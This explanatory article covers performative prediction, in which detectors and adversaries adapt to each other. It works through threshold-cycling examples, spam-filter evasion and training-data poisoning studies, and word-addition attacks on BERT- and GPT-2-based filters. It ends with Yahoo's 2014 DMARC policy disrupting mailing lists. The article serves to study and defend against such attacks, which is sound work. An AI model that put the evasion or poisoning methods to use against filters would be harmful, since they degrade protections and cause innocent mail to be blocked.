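Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for a model's settings, such as its threshold or the weight it gives each feature. Their main device is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data that the operator will see after deploying model θ. For a spam filter, D(θ) is the mail that arrives once spammers have adjusted to that filter. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty for model θ's error on case z. The performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

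PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from deploying it. We can test for stability by comparing models on that same data, but to test for optimality we have to let the data respond to each model.

Retraining a stable model produces the same model again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that this makes stability easy to check. Optimality is much harder to check, because an operator's data generally don't show how people would respond to a model it has never deployed.

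Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. Each person in the original population makes whatever change gains her most after costs but keeps her old label, and D(θ) is the resulting distribution of features and labels. The performative optimum is then the rule that best anticipates gaming. In the earlier example with likelihoods spread evenly between 0 and 1, that rule was a threshold of 0.7, and every threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable. The distribution map doesn't require costs or rational choices, so it can also describe attackers who find a gap by trial and error.

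### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the furthest the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average shift that turns one into the other. β is the smoothness of the loss, meaning how much its slope can change when a case changes by one unit. γ is its curvature, meaning how sharply it bends upwards as the model moves away from its best setting.

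If the operator changes its model by one unit, the data move by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most εβ. Because the loss curves at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβ/γ, so the next retraining changes the model by no more than that. If εβ/γ is 0.5, the distance to the stable model at least halves every round and is below a thousandth of its original size after ten rounds. If the ratio is one or more, the model may keep changing indefinitely.

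In the simplest failure that Perdomo and colleagues describe, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining on each outcome makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A tiny change in the prediction, from just under one half to just over it, flips all the data, so no value of ε is large enough to bound the reaction.

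Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender, using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could change three of their ten features: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of property loans. A formula changed these features to lower the predicted risk of default, with larger changes for larger values of ε. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and did not settle when it was large. A method that adjusts the model by one small step per round also settled for small values of ε, even though none of them met the condition that guarantees it. The conditions for guaranteed settling therefore seem stricter than necessary. However, the experiment had no bystanders, because every simulated applicant adapted.

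### A threshold that falls round by round

The theorem does not cover an operator that simply counts right and wrong flags, because the count jumps by one when a case crosses the threshold and has no curvature. Suppose such an operator scores the behaviour of 1,000 innocent people and 50 attackers from 0 to 10, and the innocent people's scores are spread evenly over this range. The threshold starts at 9, which flags 10% of innocent people. In each round, the attackers move to just below the threshold and the operator then lowers it by 1. Attacking is no longer worthwhile once the threshold reaches 6.

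| Round | Threshold | Innocent people flagged | What the attackers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 100 (10%) | Move to just below 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 200 (20%) | Move to just below 8 |
| 3 | 7 | 300 (30%) | Move to just below 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 400 (40%) | Stop attacking |

Each cut to the threshold looks worthwhile on the latest data. If missing an attacker is ten times as harmful as flagging an innocent person, lowering the threshold from 9 to 8 appears to prevent 500 units of harm while causing 100. The attackers then adapt and the benefit vanishes, but the detector keeps flagging the extra 100 innocent people, whose behaviour has not changed.

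At a threshold of 6, everyone the detector flags is innocent. An operator that retrains on these data finds 400 wrong flags and no attacks, so the best model appears to be one that flags nobody. Its staff also have good reason to loosen the threshold, since they spend their days clearing innocent people and answering complaints. If the operator raises the threshold back to 9, the attackers return and the cycle starts again, and the detector flags an average of 25% of innocent people. If the operator raises it only to 7, the threshold will alternate between 7 and 6, and the average will be 35%.

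No threshold is stable here. When the threshold is above 6, there are attackers just below it, which is a reason to lower it. When it is 6 or less, there are no attackers, which is a reason to raise it.

There is still an optimal threshold, and it is 6. After the attackers respond, a threshold of 6 results in 400 units of harm, flagging nobody results in 500, and a threshold of 9 results in 600 because it flags 100 innocent people and stops no attackers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means fitting the present data, from steering, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. The threshold of 6 works entirely by steering. The example assumes that an attack just below 7 is as harmful as one just below 9. If higher scores meant bigger thefts, the thresholds in between would at least limit the damage.

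### People who never adapt

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that cycling also occurs in the standard model of gaming. Stable thresholds exist if everyone games a threshold perfectly, but if a randomly chosen share of people, however small, never adapts, no threshold is stable and retraining swings between two thresholds.

The earlier example with evenly spread likelihoods shows how this happens. Suppose half the people at every level never game. At a threshold of 0.5, the gamers who have climbed to it are mostly undeserving, so the operator moves the threshold just above them. Slightly better gamers replace them, and the operator raises the threshold again. As it rises, the operator refuses more non-gamers with likelihoods above 0.5, most of whom deserve to pass. At about 0.58, refusing them loses more accuracy than keeping the gamers out gains, so the operator returns the threshold to 0.5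 and the cycle repeats. The share of deserving non-gamers refused rises from 25% to 34% and falls back each time, although their behavior never changes.

This result depends on gamers landing exactly on the threshold. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that if people respond imprecisely, so that the population as a whole shifts smoothly when the threshold changes, there is at least a locally stable threshold, meaning one that small adjustments would not improve. This holds even when some people never adapt. Cycling is therefore probably a greater danger with professional attackers who can test a detector repeatedly than with loan applicants guessing at a rule.

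For models that meet the smoothness and curvature conditions, people who don't react make retraining steadier. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, split the data into a share 1 − α that reacts to the model and a share α that doesn't, though it may drift for other reasons. The condition for retraining to work then loosens to

ε < γ / ((1 − α) × β)

If nine tenths of the data ignore the model, the remaining tenth can react up to ten times as strongly. But when the unreactive data drift, the stable model shifts too, and retraining has to keep adjusting. Lee and Zrnic's bound on the total extra loss grows with the distance the stable model moves, so retraining on the latest data copes with slow drift but can do badly when drift is fast.

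### A stable model can be the worst one

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this distance can be so large that the result doesn't rule out any model, and gives an example in which retraining converges on the worst possible one.

A simple version has one setting, θ, between −1 and 1. Deploying θ produces data with the single value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining is certain to converge. On any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z, so each retraining multiplies θ by 0.75 and the model shrinks towards zero, which is the only stable point. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives the performative risk:

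PR(θ) = θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −0.25θ²

The loss after deployment is highest at θ = 0 and lowest at θ = −1 and 1. Each retraining fits the current data better but increases this loss. In Miller and colleagues' problem, this happens whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. The gap between the stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large if θ has a wide enough range.

The problem is artificial and doesn't show how often real detectors behave this way, but it shows that an operator can't infer that its detector is good just because retraining leaves it unchanged. The earlier gaming example has a milder version of the same issue. An operator that starts at a threshold of 0.7 will find no reason in its data to change it, although 0.6 is also stable and has a much lower social burden.

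*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence events, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital model that predicts a patient will die. Doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because of the prediction, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct in the hospital's records.

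### Whose losses the average contains

Performative risk is an average over all cases, so it does not show how errors divide between missed attackers and wrongly flagged bystanders. The division is easiest to see in a synthetic spam experiment in *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026). Only the spam reacts to the filter there, because ordinary senders have no reason to change what they write. With b as the base rate, the performative risk in such a case splits into two parts:

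PR(θ) = b × (average loss on adversarial cases, which react to θ) + (1 − b) × (average loss on innocent cases, which don't)

Attackers can change only the first part by adapting. The second changes only when the operator changes θ.

An operator that minimises the total number of errors may be indifferent between very different outcomes. In the million-account example, a detection rate of 50% with a false positive rate of 1% means 5,000 misses and 9,900 wrong flags. A detection rate of 90% with a false positive rate of about 1.4% means 1,000 misses and 13,900 wrong flags. Both add up to 14,900 errors, but the second detector wrongly flags 4,000 more people.

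The remedy is to weight each wrong flag by all the harm it does, which can change which policy is best. In the example of the falling threshold, suppose a wrong flag does 1.5 units of harm instead of 1, because the operator overlooked half a unit that falls on the innocent person. The threshold of 6 then results in 600 units of harm, while flagging nobody results in 500. An operator that leaves out the half unit will keep flagging 40% of innocent people, even though total harm would be lower without the detector.

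Weights cannot correct for harm that is missing from the data, such as the owner's loss when a provider shuts down a stolen email account, or crimes that move to places the detector doesn't cover.

### What researchers have tested

In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain that the framework covers adversarial attacks, in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result. But they know of no study that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data each produced. Most experiments take an existing dataset and add a formula for how people react, as Perdomo and colleagues did with their credit records. The mathematics of retraining is therefore much better established than the behaviour it assumes.

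Kehrenberg and colleagues describe several obstacles to better evidence. Each deployment reveals the reaction to only one model. That reaction may take years, as when loan applicants gradually learn what a lender wants. The operator also needs true labels for the new data, and if it could get them cheaply and automatically, it wouldn't need a detector. Experimenting on people's loans or benefits may also be unethical.

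An operator might try a new detector on a small group first. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well the results of such a trial carry over to everyone else. In the worst case, people in the trial react in ways that confirm the model's predictions, while the wider population reacts in ways that defeat them. Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on the resulting error, but these limits loosen as more people respond. The more an operator changes people's behaviour, the less reliably it can learn from their responses.

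One example of this uses German records of job seekers, whose predicted risk of long-term unemployment can decide whether they get training. Fraud is a harder case because attackers may ignore a filter that covers 1% of accounts and study it closely once it covers all of them. The proofs also assume that reactions are continuous, so they don't cover attackers who all leave at once when the threshold reaches 6.

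### Telling the detector's effects from other changes

A detector may start to miss more fraud because fraudsters have adapted to it, or because of a change that would have happened anyway, such as a new way to pay or a recession. Retraining may solve the second problem, but in the first case it may prompt fraudsters to adapt again. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) reports that no single statistic identifies the kind of change, and that two changes that look alike in the data can require different responses.

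*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes an experimental method called CheckerBoard. It divides the range of a feature into bands and gives every case in a band the same arbitrary prediction. After a set number of cases, it swaps the predictions between bands. If a type of case becomes more or less common in step with the predictions it receives, the predictions are probably the cause, because other influences are unlikely to follow the same timetable.

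They tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases. When successful predictions made similar cases rarer, as when a detector drives fraudsters to other tactics, the method detected the effect in only 4% of runs at the weakest strength, 50% at a moderate strength, and at least 94% at the two highest strengths. It also raised a false alarm in 10% of runs with no effect. In the main tests, a standard tool that monitors changes in the data also detected strong effects, but it could not distinguish them from ordinary drift. Another tool, which monitors error rates for increases, missed them all because predictions that bring about their own success do not necessarily raise the error rate.

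CheckerBoard failed completely on a set of card payments to which Gower-Winter and colleagues had added an artificial reaction. Only 0.172% of the payments were fraudulent. By default, the method compares windows of 100 cases, so only about one window in six would contain any fraud. The test therefore works worst for detectors of rare crimes, which is where adaptation matters most.

The test also requires the operator to make mistakes on purpose. A bank would have to let some fraud through and refuse some honest payments, which would harm bystanders. It could instead move its threshold up and down within a narrow range at random times and watch whether fraudsters adjust their behavior. This would do less harm, but it might take a long time to detect a response because there is so little fraud to observe.

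## Spam filters that learn from the words in messages

Since the early 2000s, spammers have changed their wording to get past filters that learn from words, and operators have retrained the filters on the new spam. Laboratory studies show that retraining can make a filter treat ordinary words as evidence of spam and start blocking legitimate mail. But in independent tests of commercial filters, false positive rates are lower now than in 2009, and most products in a 2026 test blocked no legitimate mail.

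### How a filter combines words

The simplest learned filter, naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then divides the first share by the second. A ratio above one points to spam, and a ratio below one points to legitimate mail. To score a new message, the filter multiplies the ratios of the words in it:

odds of spam = (spam messages / legitimate messages) × ratio of word 1 × ratio of word 2 × …

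The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as separate evidence. "Mortgage" and "lender" often occur together, so the filter partly counts the same clue twice, and its probability estimates end up too close to 0 or 1. It can still work well. In *A Plan for Spam*, the 2002 essay that made the approach popular, Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives.

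Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the filter has these figures for four words:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Ratio | Ratio after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mortgage | 20% | 1% | 20 | 20 |
| offer | 25% | 5% | 5 | 5 |
| meeting | 2% | 10% | 1/5 | 4 |
| Thursday | 3% | 12% | 1/4 | 3 |

A message with "mortgage" and "offer" has odds of 20 × 5, or 100 to 1, of being spam, which is a probability of 99%. A filter that blocks everything above 90% blocks this message. If the spammer then adds "meeting" and "Thursday", the odds drop to 5 to 1, or 83%, and the message gets through.

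Users report the new spam and the operator retrains the filter. By now 40% of spam contains "meeting" and 36% contains "Thursday", which gives the ratios in the last column. The spammer's message now has odds of 1,200 to 1 of being spam, and the filter blocks it again. The filter also blocks an estate agent's message to a client about a meeting on Thursday to discuss an offer. Before the retraining, her message had a 20% probability of being spam. Now its odds are 60 to 1, a probability of 98%.

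Here the threshold stays at 90% and the innocent message's score changes, the reverse of the earlier examples, in which the operator lowered the threshold. The harm also depends on how well the sender knows the recipient. If the agent mentions the client's daughter, whose name is 50 times as common in the client's legitimate mail as in spam, the odds that the message is spam fall to 1.2 to 1 and it arrives, but a stranger writing for the first time has no such words to include.

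### Spammers who want their mail read

Spammers did adopt this tactic, but adding random words did little to help them. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reports his own experiment, in which only 0.04% of spam with random added words reached the inbox. He also quotes Graham's 2002 explanation that to outweigh the incriminating words, a spammer needs words that are especially common in one person's legitimate mail, such as friends' names, and has no way of finding out what they are.

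That was too optimistic for filters that many people share. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. Adding random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. Words chosen by comparing public collections of ordinary English with spam worked far better. Adding about 112 of them to each message got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, and 149 did the same for a more accurate type, maximum entropy. An attacker who could send the filter tens of thousands of test messages needed only 29 words for naive Bayes and 9 for maximum entropy.

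The attacks based on test messages cut the amount of spam blocked by between 63% and almost 100%, depending on the filter and the attack. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on examples of the altered spam, both blocked about as much as they had originally. They compared filters at a fixed false positive rate of 10%, a high figure that partly reflects users' labelling mistakes. If the retrained filters also kept to that rate, as the comparison implies, they recovered their detection rate without blocking more legitimate mail. This can only be inferred, because the study reports no separate count of wrongly blocked messages.

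In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the spammer and the filter as players in a game. They tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In one version, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, and the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times the penalty for missing spam.

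| Filter | Spammer's behaviour | Spam missed (of 481) | Legitimate mail blocked (of 2,412) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unchanged | 94 | 2 |
| Standard | Adds words | 481 | 2 |
| Anticipates the spammer | Adds words | 93 | 0 |

Evasion alone left the number of wrong blocks at two, as in the million-account example, but the operator's response reduced it to zero. Dalvi and colleagues explain that a spammer who can disguise a message will rarely send it undisguised, so a message that looks like old-fashioned spam is more likely to be innocent than it used to be. The better filter therefore lets it through.

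This is a small counterexample to the idea that adaptation must harm bystanders. The difference is two messages, and the filter had exact information about the changes the spammer could make and the penalty for each. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the better filter missed 164 spam messages and blocked one legitimate message.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and it never settled. Spammers used a set of innocent words until the filter treated them as signs of spam, then dropped them. Once the words disappeared from spam, the filter went back to treating them as signs of legitimate mail, and the spammers used them again. The filter's overall performance alternated between two levels, much like the cycling thresholds in the theory of retraining. In a real mailbox, honest senders who use those words would presumably be more likely to have their mail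 blocked in some rounds than in others, but the published results combine both kinds of error and don't show this.

Graham-Cumming found another case in which an attack made a filter let through more mail of both kinds, spam and legitimate. He sent 341,700 junk messages to a filter that retrained itself on every message, which made every spam word weaker evidence of spam. Only 101 of 3,417 real spam messages got through as a result, and the filter became slightly better at recognising legitimate mail.

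### Attackers who want legitimate mail to disappear

An attacker may instead want the filter to block innocent messages. A company bidding for a contract, for example, would gain if its rivals' bids went to the customer's spam folder. Harm to bystanders is the purpose of this attack. The attacker poisons the training data by sending mail that is full of words from legitimate messages but that the victim will correctly label as spam.

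Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested a general form of this on the same linguistics mailing list. They added about 100 common English words to every spam message in both the training and the test data. Precision fell from 84.7% to 67.1%, and in a version of the filter that ignored uninformative words it fell from 94.5% to 84.5%. Given the numbers of messages in the collection, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 9.8% in the first filter and from about 1.2% to 3.7% in the second. This fall in precision reflects more harm to bystanders, unlike the fall that occurs when adversaries simply evade a detector.

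The filter also caught all of the spam, slightly more than before, so a spammer who wants customers has no reason to mount this attack. Stern and colleagues point out that all the biggest spammers would have to cooperate, and any one of them could get more mail delivered by dropping out.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed that an attacker might disrupt a filter by supplying only a small share of its training messages. They trained SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads, on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When they added 101 poisoned messages, about 1% of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure is a little misleading, because each poisoned message contained tens of thousands of words, and together they held roughly three times as much text as all the other mail.

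A spammer could benefit indirectly if victims became so tired of searching for lost mail that they switched the filter off. But Nelson and colleagues also tested an attack useful only to a saboteur, aimed at a single message the attacker expected the victim to receive. With 300 poisoned messages in a training set of about 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how SpamBayes classified it in 60% of cases. They tried this on only 20 target messages, so the percentage is rough.

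Defences against the poisoning of SpamBayes' training data had mixed results. One measured how each new message affected the filter's accuracy on a small sample and excluded those that did too much damage from training. In a preliminary test, it caught every broad poisoning message and rejected no ordinary spam, but it couldn't detect attacks aimed at a single future message, because their harm appears only when that message arrives. Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each retraining. SpamBayes then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it marked nearly all spam as "unsure", leaving users to sort it by hand.

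Broad poisoning probably never did much harm outside the laboratory. In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) wrote that he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since his study with Stern and Shepherd. He also suggested limiting how many words a filter learns from any one message. Graham-Cumming had concluded in 2006 that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable. Neither would necessarily have heard about a quiet attack on one company's bids, so there is weaker evidence that targeted sabotage did little harm.

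### What happened to false positives

Virus Bulletin, a British security publisher, has run public tests of spam filters since 2009. In *Anti-spam comparative review May 2009*, Grooten (2009) reported that the first six products blocked an average of 5.68% of legitimate messages. One product, almost certainly misconfigured, blocked 26%, while the other five averaged 1.6%. That November, Virus Bulletin (2009) praised a Kaspersky filter for blocking only three legitimate messages, a rate of 0.141%.

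For *VBSpam email security comparative review*, the latest of these tests, Răileanu and Luca (2026) sent 1,177 legitimate messages and 97,781 spam messages through eleven products in May 2026. Nine products blocked none of the legitimate messages, and each caught more than 99% of the spam. The free filter Rspamd blocked 3.31% of legitimate mail and caught only 68% of spam. Its premium version blocked 0.17% of legitimate mail.

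One vendor, Bitdefender, appears in reviews across the whole period, including Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016) and Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2025):

| Review | Spam caught by Bitdefender | Legitimate mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | 84.2% | 1.49% |
| March 2016 | All but 25 messages | None |
| December 2025 | 99.992% | None |
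| June 2026 | 99.982% | None |

Bitdefender is among the best performers, so its record isn't typical. Coro, another vendor, blocked 0.38% of legitimate mail in the December 2025 review and none in the following June's. These results show no sign of a long-run rise in false positives. Error rates fell sharply after the first test and have stayed low for most commercial products.

Some of the fall comes from changes in the test. In 2009 the legitimate mail included newsletters and mailing lists, which are hard to tell from spam, whereas the 2026 test counted newsletters separately. Zoho Mail, one of the nine products with no other false positives, blocked two of the 53 newsletters. Vendors can also keep their results private, and those of half the products in the 2026 round did. Zero errors in 1,177 messages is statistically compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.25%. At a provider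 handling a billion legitimate messages a day, that rate would mean 2.5 million lost messages daily, so the test could miss an important change.

The largest providers could settle this, but their published figures don't show how much legitimate mail they block. Google (2023) reported that a new way of converting text into numbers for Gmail's spam classifier had raised its detection rate by 38% and lowered its false positive rate by 19.4%. Both are relative changes, so they don't give the false positive rate itself. Google also says that Gmail's protections stop more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure covers only unwanted mail. Microsoft (2026) compares email security products by the number of serious threats they miss per 1,000 users, which leaves out wrongly blocked mail.

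Google's two percentages are still informative because they moved in opposite directions, which can result from a better classifier but not from adjusting a threshold. A better classifier is also the most likely reason that two decades of evasion haven't visibly increased errors.

Operators also have a commercial reason to limit false positives, since customers notice lost mail and Virus Bulletin's scoring deducts five points for each percentage point of false positives. Evasion may still have harmed bystanders, because false positives might have fallen further without it.

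### Spam written by language models

Language models have since made it easy to write spam that reads like ordinary mail. Columbia Engineering reports that, as of April 2025, these models generated 51% of the spam in a study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda Networks. The researchers put the share at about 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier. According to the lead author, Hao, attackers mainly use the models to correct typos and grammar and have not changed their strategies. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) adds that attackers seem to be testing different wordings to see which get past defences.

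Fluent rewriting imitates legitimate email better than adding a list of innocent words, because it also removes suspicious wording. The older method of adding words can still defeat filters that use language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested filters built on two early models, BERT and GPT-2. After training, they wrongly blocked 0.96% and 1.45% of legitimate messages in a collection of company email. In the worst case, a few added words or sentences stopped them from flagging any spam.

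Personalised messages also weaken Graham's argument that a spammer can't know which words a particular recipient trusts. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, researchers automatically searched the web for information about 7,700 participants and had a model write a message to each. Participants clicked on these messages almost three times as often as on generic phishing, whether a person or a model had written the generic version. The experiment measured clicks, so it doesn't show how many of these messages a filter would stop. But a colleague's name or a current project is the kind of word that protected the estate agent's message in the earlier example. A filter that gave such words less weight would be more likely to block honest mail.

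So far, the independent tests don't show this happening. Nine products had no false positives in May 2026, a year after machine-written spam had reached about half of the total in the Columbia study. But Răileanu and Luca don't separate messages by who or what wrote them, so they could miss a higher error rate for honest people who polish their email with a language model, especially in a sample of 1,177.

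The attacks that Răileanu and Luca single out as hard to detect depend less on wording than on using a legitimate sender. One phishing message arrived as a genuine notification from Jira, a widely used service for tracking work requests. Another came from a business's Microsoft 365 account that someone had probably taken over, with a short, plain note about a purchase order and the harmful link inside an attached document. A filter could learn little from the words, and the sender passed the usual identity checks. If the filter becomes stricter with mail from that account, it may then block the business's real purchase orders.

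## Blocking email and web traffic by who sent it

Spammers can easily reword a message, but a sender's good reputation takes time to build. Many operators therefore judge mail and web traffic by its origin as well as its content. They check the domain in the sender's email address (the part after the @ sign) or the internet address of the machine that connects to them. Adversaries respond by forging trusted domains and by sending traffic through household internet connections. When Yahoo tightened its rules against forgery in April 2014, honest members of mailing lists began losing mail and subscriptions within days. Blocking by internet address also shuts out innocent people, but much of that harm would occur even if adversaries never adapted, because there are too few addresses for everyone to have their own.

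The detectors in both cases are hand-written rules, not models that learn from data. DMARC, a standard for checking the domain on an email, passes or fails each message. A blocklist contains internet addresses with a record of abuse. Both make the same kinds of error as a learned filter, and adversaries adapt to them in the same way. They also feed into learned filters. Receivers commonly use DMARC as one input to more complex decisions, according to the latest version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026). An operator can make DMARC stricter by penalizing failures more heavily.

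### How a receiver checks a domain

An email's sender can put any address in the "From" line that the recipient sees. Two older checks each tie a message to a domain, and DMARC checks whether either domain matches the one in the From line.

1. **SPF (Sender Policy Framework).** A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiver looks up the domain in the message's return address, where error reports go, and checks whether the connecting server is on that domain's list. The return address can differ from the one in the From line.
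2. **DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail).** The sending server adds a cryptographic signature on behalf of a domain. The receiver uses a key that the domain has published to check that nobody has altered the signed parts of the message.
3. **DMARC.** The receiver takes the domain from the From line and checks whether SPF or DKIM has passed for that same domain. One match is enough.
4. **The owner's policy.** If neither matches, the receiver looks up what the domain's owner would like it to do. The options are "none", "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) and "reject". The receiver is free to ignore the request.

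A forger can register a domain and pass both SPF and DKIM for it. DMARC still catches a forgery with yahoo.com in the From line, because SPF and DKIM passed for a different domain. But forgers who can no longer use the real domain can switch to one that looks like Yahoo's, or display a familiar name beside an unfamiliar address. Herr and Levine list both tactics as outside DMARC's scope.

### Yahoo's change in April 2014

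In the spring of 2014, fraudsters who had secretly gathered data on who knew whom sent phishing messages to millions of people, posing as acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. John Levine, who runs several mailing lists and later co-edited the 2026 standard, described another version of the problem in a blog post, *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014). He had heard that criminals posing as Yahoo's administrators had been using Yahoo's own servers, and that after Yahoo drove them off, they began sending forged Yahoo mail from outside. If this second-hand account is right, the forgeries were themselves an adaptation to an earlier defence.

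Yahoo responded by changing its DMARC policy to "reject", which asked every other mail provider to refuse messages that had yahoo.com in the From line and failed the check. It almost certainly made the change on Friday 4 April. Yahoo said in a statement, quoted in Word to the Wise's *Yahoo Statement on DMARC policy* (2014), that it made the change on a Friday afternoon. Word to the Wise dates the delivery failures from 4 April, and Levine was writing about them by the following Monday. Spam Resource's *DMARC and Mailing Lists* (2015) instead gives February, and Apache's *DMARC filtering on lists that munge messages* gives mid-April.

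AOL took the same step on 22 April. An AOL mail administrator said in a reply that the company "had to make that decision to curb the amount of spam" (quoted in Yoder, 2014, *aol fyi*).

### Why honest mailing lists failed

A mailing list receives a message from one member and sends copies to the rest. Most lists add a tag to the subject line and a footer explaining how to unsubscribe, and these additions break the author's DKIM signature. Lists also put their own return address on each copy to receive error reports. SPF may then pass for the list's domain, but that domain doesn't match the author's domain in the From line.

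For a message with yahoo.com in the From line, the usual results are:

| How the message travels | SPF passes for yahoo.com | Yahoo's DKIM signature is valid | DMARC result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author sends it through Yahoo | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| A forwarding service relays it unchanged | No | Yes | Pass |
| A mailing list adds a footer | No | No | Fail |
| A forger sends it from another server | No | No | Fail |

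The last two rows are identical, so the rule treats a church newsletter the same way as a forgery. Forgers didn't have to imitate mailing lists to cause this. Lists had worked this way for decades, but nobody had previously asked receivers to reject such mail from a domain with so many ordinary users.

Other subscribers suffer as well as the author. Virus Bulletin's *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists* (2014) gives the example of Alice, who posts to a list from her Yahoo account, and Bob, who subscribes with a Gmail address. Alice's message fails the check at Gmail, which returns Bob's copy to the list. The list's software treats this as a sign that Bob's address no longer works and unsubscribes him. Bob has no Yahoo account and hasn't sent anything, but he now misses everyone's messages as well as Alice's.

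Some software waits for several failures before it drops a subscriber. Suppose 300 of a list's 500 members use providers that follow Yahoo's request, and the software drops anyone after five rejected messages. One Yahoo user can then get all 300 removed by posting five times. Stephen Turnbull reported that no known mail system distinguished a DMARC rejection from any other failed delivery (quoted in Heller, 2014, *Executive summary of DMARC issues*).

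Levine saw the first part of this happen on a church mailing list. When a member wrote from a Yahoo address, Gmail, Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself all rejected the message, with error messages citing DMARC. The cause is much clearer here than in most cases of suspected harm to bystanders, where an outsider sees only that more people are complaining. The size of the harm is less clear, since these reports don't include a count of the people who lost subscriptions. The harm also varied between providers. By mid-May, according to Turnbull, Gmail was treating Yahoo's policy as advice and delivering most list mail that failed the check.

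### Was it worth it?

Yahoo apologised for the inconvenience but defended the change, saying that forgers had been "nearly stopped in their tracks" overnight. It gave no figure for the forged mail stopped, but estimated that the change affected about 30,000 email sending services, a figure that a list owner quotes in an exchange with Laszlo (2014) on a network operators' mailing list. In the same passage, Yahoo called the changes those services needed to make "not terribly difficult to implement".

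DMARC.org, the industry group that promotes the standard, had published more precise figures that February in *New Data Reveals the Significant Value in the Protection Provided by DMARC* (2014). PayPal said that American customers' reports of suspicious email had fallen by more than 70% during 2013, and that DMARC had stopped nearly 25 million attempted attacks on its customers in the holiday season. Microsoft said that phishing reports from Outlook.com users had fallen by more than half. DMARC.org called the standard an important contributing factor in these declines, so it was not the only cause.

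These figures are good evidence for PayPal's use of DMARC but little evidence about Yahoo's. PayPal sends receipts and notices straight to its customers, and few people post to hobby mailing lists from a paypal.com address, so a "reject" policy there does very little harm to bystanders. Yahoo applied the same policy to a domain that millions of people used for all their personal mail.

Kulawiec (2014), in *Yahoo DMARC breakage*, doubted that Yahoo had gained anything. He reported that at least 99% of the supposed Yahoo spam reaching his spamtraps (addresses set up to attract spam) really came from Yahoo, so DMARC would let it through. But spamtraps were unlikely to receive the mail from this attack, because the fraudsters were writing to people's acquaintances and a spamtrap is unlikely to be in anyone's address book.

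Levine's better objection was that Yahoo could refuse forged Yahoo mail at its own servers without asking everyone else to do the same. That would have protected Yahoo's users from fake administrators and spared most of the lists' other members, but a Yahoo user's friends at Gmail or Hotmail would have kept receiving forgeries. How much Yahoo is to blame therefore depends on how many of the victims used other providers, which Yahoo didn't publish.

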